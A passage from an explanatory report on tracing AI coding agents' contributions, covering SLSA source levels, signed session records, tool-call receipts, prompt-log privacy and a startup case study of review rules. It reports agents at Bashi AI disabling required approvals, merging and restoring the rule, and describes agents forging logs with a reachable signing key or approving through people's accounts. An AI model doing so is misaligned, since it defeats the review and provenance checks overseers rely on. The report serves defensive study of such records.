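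Build provenance makes the other records more useful because it connects them to software that people actually run. Suppose a model turns out to mishandle two-digit years, and a company wants to know whether it has installed any code from that model. The company can hash its copy of Maya's package, find the matching attestation and get the commit. Without provenance, it would have to assume that the package came from this repository. The commit identifies the state of the whole project, including years of earlier work, so the company then has to search the project's history for agent markers. That search can find only the commits that were marked, which in the MIP\* = RE project were 28.4% of the agents' commits.

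## SLSA source levels and agents as contributors

A build attestation traces Maya's package back to a commit, but not to the people or programs behind that commit. SLSA's Source track covers the earlier steps, from a proposed change to its arrival on a protected branch. SLSA added the track to its specification in version 1.2, which its blog announced on 24 November 2025. The track defines roles for people and for bots, but a coding agent that works from one developer's prompt doesn't fit either kind of role well.

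### The four source levels

SLSA places some requirements on the organisation that owns a repository and others on its "source control system", meaning the code host and any services that work alongside it. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Main requirement | What it adds for Maya's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | Keep the code in a version control system | A fixed identifier for her squashed commit |
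| Source 2 | Preserve history and issue source provenance | A record of when the main branch moved to that commit and who moved it |
| Source 3 | Enforce the organisation's own rules | Evidence that, for example, the tests had to pass first |
| Source 4 | Have two trusted people review every change | Evidence that two people agreed to the fix |

At Level 2, the host must refuse force pushes, which replace a branch's history, and nobody may move or delete a release tag. The students who swapped their project's history for an invented one would have had to get around the ban on force pushes. An organisation may still remove content for legal or privacy reasons, and it may keep its log of those removals private.

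At Level 3, the organisation can choose its own rules, but the host has to enforce them continuously. If an administrator, or an agent with an administrator's token, turned off a rule for ten minutes and merged a change, the organisation could claim continuous enforcement only from a later commit.

The SLSA community had put off deciding on two-party review because its members disagreed. According to SLSA's report of the meeting that revived the idea, companies often adopt two-party review first, while small projects can find it very difficult. The participants put it at the top level, Level 4, so that a project with one maintainer could still reach Level 3. In *Supply Chain Robots, Electric Sheep, and SLSA*, Smith (2025) calls Level 4 the "gold standard" for production code at the software company SAS.

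### What source provenance records

Source provenance is the code host's record of how a commit reached a protected branch. The host must issue it when it updates the branch, so nobody can reconstruct it later. The record must show when each change happened, who made it and which commit resulted. Anyone who can read the commit must also be able to read its provenance.

SLSA version 1.2 recommends, but doesn't require, that "who" refer to an account the host authenticated. An earlier draft required the authenticated identity and allowed Git's author and committer fields only as extra information, because users supply them. The provenance for Maya's squashed commit would name her account, since she merged the change, but it wouldn't necessarily mention the agent.

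A code host could add the agent to source provenance, but SLSA doesn't specify how. It leaves the format to each host because hosts work in different ways. Its examples include "a TBD attestation" for a commit's parents and the actors involved. Build provenance has a recommended layout with named fields, but source provenance has no standard field even for the person who merged a change, let alone for an agent, a model or a prompt. GitHub could copy the `actor_is_agent` field from its audit log into source provenance and still comply with SLSA, but a program written to read GitHub's records might not be able to read GitLab's.

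The agent's original commit may have no provenance, because SLSA accepts that a host can make no claims about commits on an unprotected side branch. A squash merge then keeps that commit off the main branch. SLSA lists squash merging among its optional controls. An ordinary merge commit brings every intermediate commit into the main branch's history, including versions that nobody reviewed, and an attacker could trick someone into using one of those. Squash merging is therefore a good security measure, even though it combines the agent's lines with Maya's.

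Another optional control would help with attribution by having the host preserve the description and discussion of each change, link them to the commit and prevent later edits. If Maya's pull request mentioned the agent or linked to its session, that text would survive the squash.

### The summary for users

Because provenance formats differ, SLSA also requires a short standard document called a verification summary attestation. The code host, or a service acting for it, examines the evidence and states which level the commit meets. This invented summary for Maya's squashed commit follows SLSA's example, with descriptions in place of web addresses:

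```
{
  "_type": "<in-toto statement, version 1>",
  "subject": [{
    "uri": "<address of the commit>",
    "digest": { "gitCommit": "e5b7a2..." },
    "annotations": { "sourceRefs": ["refs/heads/main"] }
  }],
  "predicateType": "<SLSA verification summary, version 1>",
  "predicate": {
    "verifier": { "id": "<service that checked the evidence>" },
    "timeVerified": "2026-05-29T09:14:00Z",
    "resourceUri": "<Maya's project>",
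    "policy": { "uri": "<the project's source policy>" },
    "verificationResult": "PASSED",
    "verifiedLevels": ["SLSA_SOURCE_LEVEL_3"]
  }
}
```

A program that checks the summary starts with a list of issuers it trusts and the highest level it will accept from each. It might accept a Level 3 claim from one host but treat the same claim from another as Level 2. It then compares the commit, repository, branch and level with the values it expects. It checks the branch because a commit from an experimental branch could also have a valid summary. A cautious user can also read the full provenance, but has to learn the host's format first.

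The specification contains two inconsistencies that appear to be left over from earlier drafts. Its list of values for `verifiedLevels` ends at Level 3, so a strict program might reject a Level 4 claim. Provenance also starts at Level 3 in its verification guide but at Level 2 in its requirements. SLSA's working draft still had both inconsistencies in October 2026.

From Level 3, an organisation can add its own properties to the summary, with names that begin with `ORG_SOURCE_`. Maya's organisation could reject every commit that lacks an `Agent:` trailer and advertise the rule as `ORG_SOURCE_AGENT_TRAILER`. Users would then know that the host had enforced the rule, which a trailer alone can't show, but they still wouldn't know whether the trailers were true. SLSA lets each organisation define what its properties mean, so another organisation could use the same name for a different rule.

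### Trusted persons and trusted robots

SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation authorises to propose and approve changes, so no agent can qualify, however good its reviews are. A trusted robot is automation that the organisation authorises to act in "explicitly defined contexts", and its "identity and codebase cannot be unilaterally influenced", meaning that no single person should be able to take over the bot's account or change its program.

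SLSA gives Dependabot as an example of a robot that might receive special permission. GitHub controls its account and code, and Maya can't instruct it to rewrite the date parser.

The definition's literal wording could also cover Copilot's cloud agent, because Maya can't log in as Copilot or alter its model or harness. But she writes the prompt, which affects the code far more than a setting in Dependabot does. If the definition is meant to stop one person from using a bot to get around the rules, an agent that follows one person's prompt shouldn't qualify. SLSA's list of threats supports this reading, because it includes people who can "control or influence" several accounts with review rights.

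The influence may also come from outside the project. Under SLSA's definitions, an untrusted person may propose a change but not approve one. However, when Maya assigns a stranger's bug report to an agent, the report becomes part of the agent's instructions. Level 4 requires two people to agree to any change to an instruction file such as `AGENTS.md` on the main branch, but it doesn't require anyone to review an issue or a web page before an agent reads it.

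Outsiders can influence Dependabot too, since anyone who publishes a new version of a dependency affects what it proposes. But Dependabot can propose only a narrow kind of change, while a coding agent can propose almost anything. SLSA doesn't specify how much outside influence is acceptable.

An organisation could bring an agent closer to the definition by fixing its prompt in a reviewed file, running it on a schedule and giving it one narrow task with no access to issues. It could also hold the agent's own software to a high standard. SLSA's example for robots that contribute code is software with Build Level 3 provenance that comes from Level 4 source. A harness could meet that standard, but a model's weights come out of training, so two people can't review them line by line as they would a program.

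An agent that doesn't qualify as a trusted robot has no role in the specification, because even the "untrusted" role is for humans. If the agent runs on Maya's laptop with her login, the host attributes its changes to Maya, who is a trusted person.

SLSA is considering a ban on bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. A ban would make stolen credentials less useful, but would also rule out the personal access token that Cognition describes as the simpler way to give Devin its own account.

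### Agents' changes at Level 4

At Level 4, either one trusted person must upload the change and another must review it, or two trusted people must review it. The table applies this rule to Maya's fix, assuming the organisation has made no exception for robots.

| Account that uploads | Account that approves | Trusted people on record | Level 4 on record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own | Maya's | Maya | No |
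| Agent's own | Tom's | Tom | No |
| Agent's own | Maya's and Tom's | Maya and Tom | Yes |
| Maya's, used by an agent | Tom's | Maya and Tom | Yes |
| Agent's own | Second agent's own | None | No |
| Maya's, used by an agent | Tom's, used by an agent | Maya and Tom | Yes, wrongly |

When an agent writes the fix under its own account and only Maya reviews it, one trusted person has taken part, so the change needs another reviewer. SLSA's advice on compromised bots is likewise to require two-person review "ignoring the robot".

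The second row is harder to justify. Maya asked for the fix and Tom reviewed it, so two people were involved, but on a strict reading only Tom counts, and Maya would also have to approve the change.

If Maya's agent instead pushes the same 40 lines with her login, Tom's approval is enough, because Maya counts as the uploader even if she has never looked at the code. Level 4 therefore requires two reviewers when a team gives its agent a separate account, but only one when the agent uses a developer's account. This unintentionally gives teams a reason to use the developer's account, which makes attribution worse.

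A host could remove this advantage by counting the requester as the uploader, much as GitLab attributes an agent's merge request to the person who prompted it. Under both arrangements, Tom's approval would then be enough, but Maya's approval of her own request would not. Version 1.2 doesn't define "uploader", so a host could interpret it this way. The earlier draft defined a proposer as the actor that proposes or uploads a change, which would more clearly have meant the agent.

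Tom's review still protects the code when the agent uses Maya's account, because an agent that malfunctions or follows a stranger's instructions can't merge its work with her login alone. But Tom may be the only person who has seen the code, whereas both of them would have seen it if Maya had typed it herself. Level 4 also requires review of the final version, so if the agent pushes another fix after Tom approves, he has to review that too.

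When a second agent reviews the code under its own account, no trusted person has taken part and the change fails. If that agent uses Tom's account, the host counts two people and can issue a false Level 4 summary. If Maya controls both agents, she has approved her own change through two accounts, an attack that SLSA lists, even if the agents come from different companies. SLSA makes the organisation responsible for preventing this and suggests barring bots from contributing or reviewing, or requiring more human reviewers when they do.

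An organisation can permanently exempt a trusted robot from all of these requirements, for example by letting it merge changes without two reviews. SLSA's requirements allow this, but its list of threats recommends human review even for a bot's changes. The standard summary has no field for exceptions, so a user who sees a Level 4 claim can't tell from the summary whether two people reviewed the latest commit or a bot merged it.

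The earlier draft described a trusted robot as able to "propose and/or approve changes", but version 1.2 dropped that wording. That was sensible for agents, because one prompt could otherwise have produced both the code and its official approval.

### Proposals about agents

Two requests on SLSA's GitHub page concern agents, but neither covers how to treat them as contributors. In issue 1594, razashariff proposed four levels for AI agents that companies deploy. An agent from an unknown source would be at Level 0, and one whose code, tools, model and configuration all have strong provenance would be at Level 3. These levels could help Maya's employer decide which agent to install, but wouldn't identify the commits that the agent made afterwards. The project's board marks the issue as done, although the working draft has no track for agents.

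ScopeBlind makes a tool that signs a receipt for each action an agent takes. In issue 1606, it asked SLSA to recognise the software that runs agents as a build platform. In its example, an agent installs dependencies, builds a package and tests it, and a policy then blocks it from publishing without a human. The receipts cover each step, including the refusal. ScopeBlind argues that keeping the signing key in a secure chip would bring such a system to Build Level 3. The chip would make the key hard to steal, but Level 3 also requires the platform to isolate builds from one another, which a chip doesn't do.

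SLSA's plans don't seem to include agents yet. SLSA's *Current activities* listed two tracks in late November 2026, one for build environments and one for dependencies. In October, the working draft had the same definitions of trusted persons and robots as version 1.2.

Some developers have begun to combine SLSA with records designed for agents. The TODO Group (2026), a network of open-source offices, describes OpenFab, a system that turns a request into code, runs checks on it and signs an attestation. A project can require approval from a set number of people, such as two out of five, so that nobody merges their own work. OpenFab records these approvals as evidence. This would make the record of human review portable, but its reliability would still depend on people keeping agents away from their credentials.

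### source-tool, gittuf and the code hosts

Projects on GitHub can try the Source track with SLSA's *source tool*, a proof of concept that works through GitHub Actions. It checks whether a repository's controls are in place and issues attestations for each commit. A separate repository lists the level and controls that each project claims.

*SLSA End-to-End With AMPEL & Friends* (2025), a guest post on SLSA's blog, connects these attestations to a build. Before each release of its demonstration project, a joke program called Fritoto, an automated job looks in the commit's Git notes for a summary showing at least Source Level 3 and checks that SLSA's own workflow signed it. If the note is missing, the release stops. This is safer than Git AI's arrangement, where a missing note can make an agent's code look like a person's.

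The tool appears to have few users so far. In July 2026, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, listed its GitHub repository with 18 stars and 27 open issues.

gittuf, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, keeps security policies and signed evidence inside the repository, so people can check them independently of the code host. According to gittuf's *github-app*, when Tom approves a pull request on GitHub, the app adds a signed attestation of his approval to the repository. It also shows on the pull request whether the approvals satisfy the project's policy. The app's makers say projects can use these attestations for the Source track, but the app would record the same approval if an agent had used Tom's account.

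gittuf can also authorise a change by naming the branch, its previous commit and the tree that should result. Because the tree covers only the files, a squash merge with the expected files would still match the authorisation, even though the new commit has a different hash. If the agent changed one more line after the approval, the tree would no longer match.

GitHub and GitLab provide many of the controls that the track requires, including protected branches and required reviews. But as of early December 2026, neither appears to issue SLSA source provenance or summaries itself. Under SLSA's rules, a commit without a summary is at Source Level 0, so a GitHub project that has required two human reviewers for years is at Level 0 until it adds a service to issue the summaries.

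GitHub's push attribution preview could supply part of the missing evidence if a service copied the pusher's account into source provenance. If Maya's local agent made the push, though, the recorded account would still be hers.

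## Signed records that tie agent sessions to commits

SLSA has no standard field for an agent or a prompt, but in-toto lets anyone define a new type of signed statement. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) defines one that lists the sessions behind a commit, with a hash of each session's log. A colleague looking at Maya's squashed commit could use this statement to find out which harness and model ran, which tools the agent used and what Maya asked for. A line record from Git AI can also lead to a session, but it has no signature that would reveal later changes.

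So far this is only a design, and Kainan and Hershman report no deployment. Both work for JFrog, which sells release-control software and would profit if companies kept such records. In a September product announcement, *Every Release Needs a Chain of Custody* (2026), JFrog promised signed evidence of agent sessions "later this year".

### From a session to a log

A program running alongside the harness writes one log for each session. It can get the events by subscribing to the harness's hooks, reading the transcript the harness already keeps, or acting as a proxy that records whatever passes between the harness and the model or tools.

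For Maya's fix, the log would begin with her prompt, followed by the model's reasoning, each tool call and its result, and the agent's reply. Every event has an identifier and a time, and an event that writes to a file can include a hash of the new version. If a planning agent had started the session, the log could also record the planner's session as the parent.

Each method records only the events that reach it, so none would have an entry for code that Maya pasted in from a chatbot in her browser.

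### From the log to a signed statement

The commit's hash doesn't exist when the session starts. The recording program therefore groups related sessions under a temporary identifier, such as the name of the branch. Once the commit exists, the program uploads the logs to a registry, computes a SHA-256 hash of each one, and signs a statement that has the commit as its subject. This invented statement for Maya's fix leaves out some optional fields:

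```
{
  "_type": "<in-toto statement, version 1>",
  "subject": [{
    "uri": "<address of the commit>",
    "digest": { "gitCommit": "e5b7a2..." }
  }],
  "predicateType": "<agentic process evidence, version 0.1>",
  "predicate": {
    "processType": "code-development",
    "providers": [{
      "harness": { "name": "example-agent", "version": "2.1" },
      "languageModels": [{
        "inferenceProvider": "example/model-4",
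        "resolved": "example/model-4-20260501"
      }]
    }],
    "sessionsLogs": [{
      "uri": "<address of the log>",
      "digest": { "sha256": "90be14..." }
    }],
    "tools": [{ "name": "Read" }, { "name": "Write" }],
    "custom": {
      "requirements": [{ "issue": "<ticket for the date bug>" }]
    },
    "result": "COMPLETED",
    "owner": "maya@example.com",
    "reviewers": ["maya@example.com"],
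    "startTimestamp": "2026-05-28T20:11:05Z",
    "endTimestamp": "2026-05-29T09:12:00Z"
  },
  "createdAt": "2026-05-29T09:12:20Z",
  "createdBy": "agent-runtime-tool"
}
```

The main fields cover more than any trailer does, although several are optional:

| Field | Content | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| `harness` | Name and version of the software that ran the model | Yes |
| `languageModels` | Model requested and model used | No |
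| `tools` | Tools used, with versions if known | No |
| `requirements` | Tickets that describe the task | No |
| `owner` | Login or email of the accountable person | Yes |
| `reviewers` | Logins or emails of people who oversaw the work | Only when a developer works with the agent |

Recording both the requested model and the one used would help with options such as GitHub's "Auto". But the model field is optional, so a valid statement might omit both.

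The statement covers the whole commit, so it doesn't separate Maya's 5 lines from the agent's 35. Kainan and Hershman suggest linking the statement to a line-level format such as Agent Trace in future.

The paper recommends a statement about the commit that reaches the main branch, because amending and rebasing replace earlier commits. But it also calls for a check before the merge, when Maya's squashed commit doesn't exist yet. A project that squashes commits would therefore need two statements listing the same logs, one for the last commit on the side branch and one for the squashed commit.

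### The check before a merge or release

Before the merge, a program that the agent can't control fetches the statement from the registry. It does the usual checks on the attestation's signature and subject, and confirms that every log still has the listed hash. It then compares the fields with the organisation's rules, which might allow only certain models or require a named reviewer. If the statement is missing or any check fails, the program blocks the merge. A project could repeat these checks before a release.

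GitHub treats a skipped check as a pass, even when the project requires that check, so the program has to report a failure when it finds no statement. The agent might also push another commit after the check. Koch recommends checking again immediately before the merge, against the exact commit and the exact version of the rules.

Some rules need judgement, such as a requirement that the agent follow the project's architecture guidelines. For these, Kainan and Hershman propose that another model read the logs and issue its verdict as a second signed statement. The signature would protect the verdict from later changes, but the model could still have misread the logs.

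A company could also search the registry from sessions to commits, by listing the recorded sessions that used a faulty model and finding the commits they produced. This search would be more complete than a search for trailers if the company recorded most of its sessions.

### Signing outputs, code states and tool calls

Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, describe a different design for agents that pass work between organisations. Suppose a planning agent at Maya's company hands the date bug to a coding agent at another firm. The second firm's software signs a hash of the exact code it returns, and both firms sign a record of the delegation.

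The second signature on the delegation matters if a key leaks. In simpler formats, only the company that receives the work signs, so a thief with its key could claim that any other company had delegated the work. With Liu and Yu's format, the thief would also need that other company's key. The records add little time. In a test with a local language model, a task took 813 milliseconds on average with them and 771 without.

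One signature is enough for two agents at the same company, so the format would add little if Maya ran both on her laptop. The format also covers the code the second firm returned but not the commit, so an investigator would still have to match the code to the commit.

*EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* (Santos, 2026) describes a program that records successive states of the code. Each record contains a prompt, the resulting change and a hash of the content. The program puts the full record on a public file-sharing network and its hash on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can easily rewrite. Anyone can then check that the record existed by a certain time and that nobody has altered it since.

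Santos's trial had only 14 entries on a test network, all controlled by one key. Estimated fees are about $18 to $35 per 10,000 entries. Santos recommends cheaper, established services such as Sigstore's public log for people who need only a timestamp.

Tool-call receipts cover single actions, and their value depends on who signs them. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the software that runs the agent signs a receipt for each call, using a key the model can't reach, and then compares the model's answer with the receipts. In tests with deliberately inserted errors, this caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened. The receipts work well for catching a model's mistakes, but they are weaker evidence in a dispute with the company that runs the agent, because that company holds the key. The signature also uses a shared secret,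 so anyone who can check a receipt can forge one.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) moves the signing key to the service that receives the agent's call. The service signs a receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. GitHub could issue such a receipt when Maya's agent pushed its commit. No service could issue one for the 40 lines themselves, because the agent wrote them to a file on her laptop without calling a service. According to Figuera, no service has adopted the system.

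### Five ways the record can fail

The table shows whether each design would reveal five kinds of failure. For receipts, it uses Figuera's version.

| Failure | Session evidence | Delegation records | Blockchain records | Receipts from services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session never captured | Only if the commit has no statement | Only if the recipient insists on a signature | No | Only if the agent called a participating service |
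| Log altered before signing | No | No | No | Yes, for calls that a service saw |
| False owner | No | Only a false delegating organisation | No | No |
| Deleted record | Only if a check follows | If part of the chain is missing | Yes | Yes, but a search may omit entries |
| Signing key within the agent's reach | No | Only for links between organisations | No | The agent can't reach the service's key |

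If the recording program misses Maya's only session, her commit has no statement and the check blocks it. But if she uses three sessions and the program misses one, it signs a statement that lists only the other two. The signature and both hashes are valid, so the commit passes.

**A log altered before signing.** A log's hash can reveal only changes made after the hash is computed. If Maya deletes a prompt telling the agent to ignore a failing test before then, the hash will match the shortened log. Some editing before signing is normal. In the paper's example, the session ended almost 19 minutes before the commit, but its log contains the commit's hash, so a program must have added that hash later. The final log wouldn't show whether anything else had changed at the same time.

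**The `owner` field can be false.** It holds a login or an email address, and the signature would be just as valid with Tom's address as with Maya's. In the paper's example of an agent working alone, `owner` is the identity the agent runs under, so if Tom started a session on Maya's computer, the statement would probably name her. Similarly, a completed `reviewers` field doesn't mean that a second person looked at the code. In the paper's example of a developer working with an agent, the same person is owner and reviewer.

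A signature can reveal that a record was changed, but not that it was deleted. The check would detect a missing record before a merge or release, but it might not run again after that. A blockchain entry would at least show that the record had existed, even if its content was gone.

A log can reveal deletions if each entry includes a hash of the one before, as Git commits do. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested this by deleting entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The hashes revealed nine of the deletions and missed only that of the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. Adding a combined hash for every 100 events revealed that one too. Neither method can detect events that never reached the recorder, and the paper excludes detecting them from its goals.

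**The agent can reach the signing key.** If the key is in an ordinary file on Maya's laptop, an agent running commands with her permissions could read it, then invent a session, name any owner and sign the result. Kainan and Hershman therefore require that the key and the stored logs be inaccessible to the agent's tools. This is the most serious of the five failures, because an agent with the key could cause several of the others.

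### Why a signature doesn't make a claim true

A valid signature on a session record, like one on a commit, shows only that somebody with the key signed those exact bytes. The record's accuracy depends on how the recorder got the information in it.

One of Kainan and Hershman's examples accidentally shows this. The log includes a hash of a file after the agent has supposedly added code to it, but the value is the SHA-256 hash of an empty file. The error is harmless in an illustration with placeholder code, but a signature on a real log with the same error would still be valid.

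### Independent recorders

Some of these failures are much harder to cause if someone other than the agent or its user keeps the record. Maya's employer could run the recorder on a separate server, store the logs there and keep the signing key in a system that developers' computers can't read. The agent could then no longer rewrite a log or sign a false one, and Maya couldn't delete a session by clearing a folder on her laptop.

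*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) describes a session record in which a server signs the start, links each entry to the previous one, and signs the end. Each entry is saved before its action takes effect, so an agent can't act first and alter the record afterwards. This guarantee covers only types of action listed in advance. If the list includes file edits but not shell commands, an agent could change a file through the shell without leaving an entry.

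An independent recorder could also reduce false owner fields by taking the name from the company's login system instead of from the agent. The field would then show whose account started the session, but it could still name the wrong person if Tom used Maya's unlocked computer.

A recorder doesn't have to capture everything if other systems confirm the facts they are best placed to check. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes a scheme in which an agent must collect separate signed confirmations from the test system, the code-review system and the security scanner before deploying software. Each confirmation expires and is valid only for that deployment. An agent that forged its own session log would still lack a signature from the review system. But the scheme depends on each system being right, and a leaked signing key would make that system's confirmations unreliable.

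An independent recorder also has to be placed where the agent's activity will pass through it. A company can block direct connections to AI models and force all traffic through its proxy, but it can't easily record a developer who gets code from an agent on a personal computer and retypes it at work.

### Rejecting changes without evidence

A rule that blocks any commit without a valid statement would address two of the failures by catching commits whose sessions all went unrecorded and commits whose statements somebody deleted before the check. Unlike an optional trailer, it would also give developers a reason to keep the recorder working.

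In Kainan and Hershman's format, a statement about code development must list at least one agent session, so a commit that Maya typed by hand can't have a statement. If a project requires one for every commit, she can't merge her own work. If it exempts handwritten code, an agent running without the recorder can use the same exemption, because its commit looks like hers. The project could ask people to sign a declaration that they used no agent. The signature would clearly show who made the claim, but the claim would again go unchecked.

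The rule works better where people don't commit directly. If a team's agents run only on a company server, the server can record every session, and the project can reject any commit from that server that lacks a statement. On Maya's laptop, where she and the agent edit the same files, the rule can show that some agent sessions have records, but not that all of them do.

A stricter rule could use the file hashes in the logs. If `dates.py` in the commit differs from the version that the last recorded session left, something changed the file afterwards. In this example, Maya corrected 5 lines, which would raise the same alarm as an unrecorded agent's edit. Reviewers would have to ask her whether she or an agent made the change, and in a busy project they might soon start ignoring the alarm.

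### The privacy cost of keeping prompts

A full session log can contain much more than the request behind a change. An agent may read a file of passwords or print customer records while testing, and the results of its tool calls go into the log. Developers also write prompts casually and may include complaints about colleagues or questions they would rather not ask in public.

Users of AI code editors already worry about what happens to their data. In *Impossible to hide secret* (2026), a study of problems they reported, unclear policies accounted for 12.4% of the privacy problems and exposed secrets for 5.2%. Some users were unsure what administrators could see when they used a company account for personal projects. A compulsory log of every prompt would make that uncertainty worse unless the company explained who could read it.

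The designs handle this in very different ways:

| Design | What it keeps | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Session evidence | Full logs, including the model's reasoning | Anyone with access to a log can read everything in it |
| Agent Flight Recorder | Encrypted actions and results, without the model's reasoning | Someone has to manage the keys for years |
| Receipts from services | Hashes of inputs and outputs | The hashes can confirm a saved prompt but can't recover a lost one |
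| Blockchain records | Prompts and changes in public | Nobody can reliably erase them |

The last approach is hard to justify for most commercial work. Santos acknowledges that such public records conflict with rights to erasure under European and Brazilian law. He tested the system only on material created for testing. Encrypting the records before publishing them would help, but anyone who later obtained the key could read them.

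Encryption with a separate key for each event is more promising. Under Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand gets only three keys. The company can also make old records unreadable by destroying the keys it used to derive the event keys. The paper leaves open whether that would satisfy European data-protection law. A court could also demand a key that decrypts a whole batch of events.

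Removing sensitive text from a log after signing changes the hash, so the log would no longer match its statement. Removing the text before signing avoids this mismatch but carries the same risk as altering a log. A program that deletes passwords could also delete an instruction that the company would prefer to hide, and the signature would look the same. The independent recorder should therefore remove the text itself and mark where and why it did so.

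A company can also delete the whole log and keep the statement. It would still know which harness ran and, if the optional fields were filled in, which model and tools. But nobody could check what Maya had asked for, which might hurt her if she needed to show that the agent had gone beyond her request. The statement would still contain her email address, and perhaps a written summary of the task, and nobody can remove either without invalidating the signature.

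The law doesn't settle how long to keep prompts. From December 2027, some high-risk AI systems in the EU will have to keep logs for at least six months, but Kainan and Hershman point out that the rule doesn't automatically cover tools used to develop other products. For ordinary software, the best compromise is probably to keep the prompts and tool calls encrypted for about a year, leave out the model's reasoning, and keep the signed statements for as long as anyone uses the code. Someone investigating a bug in the second year could still trace the code to a model and a ticket, but not to the prompt.

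## Who gave the instruction and who approved the change

A session log can show what somebody asked an agent to do and what the agent did. A change also needs somebody to accept it, and the only trace of that decision may be an approval from an account that a person shares with an agent. Five acts lie behind a merged change, and a different person or program can perform each one:

| Act | In Maya's example | Usual evidence | What it leaves open |
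|---|---|---|---|
| Instructing | Maya asks for the fix | Prompt in the session log | Whether other text redirected the agent |
| Writing | The agent and Maya write the lines | Line records, agent markers | Who wrote any pasted code |
| Reviewing | Unknown on Tom's side | Review comments | What anyone read |
| Deciding to accept | Maya keeps the agent's 35 lines; unknown on Tom's side | Often none | Who decided |
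| Merging | Maya merges the change | The code host's merge record | Whether a person or an agent gave the command |

The approval from Tom's account is the project's evidence for two of these acts, reviewing and deciding. On GitHub, the approval records an account, a commit, a state such as "approved" and a time. It doesn't show whether Tom read the code or told an agent to approve anything that passed the tests.

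### Reviews and merges in public projects

Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, compared who started and who merged 29,585 pull requests linked to coding agents. Accounts they classified as agents or bots carried out only 54 of the merges, or 0.24%. In 33 of these, a person had already reviewed the change, so the bot was probably carrying out a human decision. The other 21 had no recorded review. The logs show which account merged them but not who made the decision, which could have been an agent or a person who had set the project to merge automatically once the tests passed.

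Agents may have authorised more merges by themselves than the 21 that Chung and Hassan treat as an upper limit. Chung and Hassan classified accounts by GitHub's account type and login name, so if Maya's agent merges a change with her login, the merge counts as human.

The same problem affects their finding that people started at least 95.6% of the pull requests linked to OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools, while agents started at least 96% of those linked to Copilot, Cursor and Devin. They conclude that people direct the first group of tools more closely. But they counted whoever made the first commit as the starter, and Claude Code normally commits under the developer's name, so some of the difference may come from the tools' default settings.

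Reviews are also hard to interpret. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) counted the recorded reviews on 33,596 agent pull requests in popular projects. They found no reviews on 20,621 (61%), only agents' reviews on 7,625, and reviews involving people on the remaining 5,350 (16%). The true share reviewed by people could be higher, since maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment, or lower, if some of the "human" reviews came from agents using people's accounts. As Chung and Hassan point out, a human review that took 30 seconds also looks the same in the event log as one that took an hour.

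Researchers who study public projects rarely have the agents' session logs, so they can't check who was behind an account. They can check this more easily at a small company that has both the session logs and the commit history.

### The review rule at Bashi AI

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) studies all 786 pull requests merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026 into the product repository of Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software. All three people on the engineering team used Claude Code. Manji, the company's technical lead, ran many sessions in parallel. One session assigned work and ran the merges, another reviewed colleagues' pull requests and submitted approvals, and others wrote code.

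None of the agents had a GitHub account. Manji's sessions used Manji's own login, the "lead account", which could open, approve and merge pull requests and change the rules protecting the main branch.

Agents took part in most of the work. An explicit agent marker appeared on 229 of the pull requests, and the lead account opened another 428 without one. Manji assumed those also came from agents and tested this on the 342 recent enough to have saved transcripts. For 330 of them, a transcript contained the command that opened the pull request. Markers alone would have identified only 35% of the 657 pull requests that Manji linked to agents.

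The company required approval from an account other than the author's and a passing test run before a change could enter the main branch. Until 27 September, administrators could bypass the approval, and they did so for most merges. The team then followed the rule with exceptions for a few days, and without exceptions from 3 October.

Manji didn't assume that GitHub had enforced the rule, and recalculated the result for every merge except those of a bot that updates dependencies. The calculation has three steps:

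1. Find the last commit on the pull request's branch.
2. Look for an approval of exactly that commit, from an account other than the author's, that came before the merge and that nobody had withdrawn.
3. Take the latest required test run on that commit that began before the merge, and check that it also finished successfully before the merge.

Only 103 of 391 merges passed before 28 September, and 41 of 59 passed during the next five days. From 3 October, all 263 merges into the main branch passed.

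The failures just before October show how much the lead account could do. On 29 September an agent ran a script that set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the rule ten seconds later. During a security clean-up over the next two days, agents repeatedly turned enforcement off, made a single merge and turned it back on. Every change to the protection settings in the transcripts came from an agent session, although the transcripts wouldn't include any changes Manji made on GitHub's website.

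The rule also covered only the main and production branches. On 14 October an agent merged seven related pull requests into unprotected working branches in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the branch below it, so the next pull request's approval referred to an older commit and the tests hadn't run on the new one. Six of the seven merges therefore failed Manji's calculation. The combined change later reached the main branch with a new approval and a passing test run, but GitHub's history still shows the technical lead merging six changes on outdated approvals.

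### Matching approvals to agent sessions

The perfect result for October shows that a second account approved each change. To find out who had used that account, Manji examined about 2,240 session files saved on the lead's computer. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so the files went back only to 14 September, but they covered the whole period the team worked under the rule.

Manji searched the files for every kind of command that could approve or merge a pull request, including direct commands, calls to GitHub's API, the company's own scripts, and loops that handled several pull requests. Manji then matched each command to the GitHub event that followed it. A direct command had to come no more than ten minutes before the event. Scripts were allowed up to four hours because some wait for tests to finish.

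Manji then checked 15 randomly chosen approval matches and 15 merge matches by hand. All the approval matches and 14 of the merge matches were correct. In the other merge, the method had picked an agent command that never finished, and a later agent command had merged the change. Even 15 correct out of 15 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 18%. But a mistake like the one Manji found wouldn't affect the conclusion, because it only confuses two agent commands. Crediting an agent with an approval that Manji had clicked by hand would be more serious, and Manji found no such cases in the sample.

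From 28 September to 16 October, the lead account approved 86 pull requests by colleagues, and an agent session submitted each approval. In most cases the session ran a script that read the test results for the exact commit and approved only if every test had passed. The lead account also made 317 merges in that period. For all but 7, Manji found that an agent had given the command, run a script or told GitHub to merge once the conditions were met.

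### Why the 71 approvals have unknown deciders

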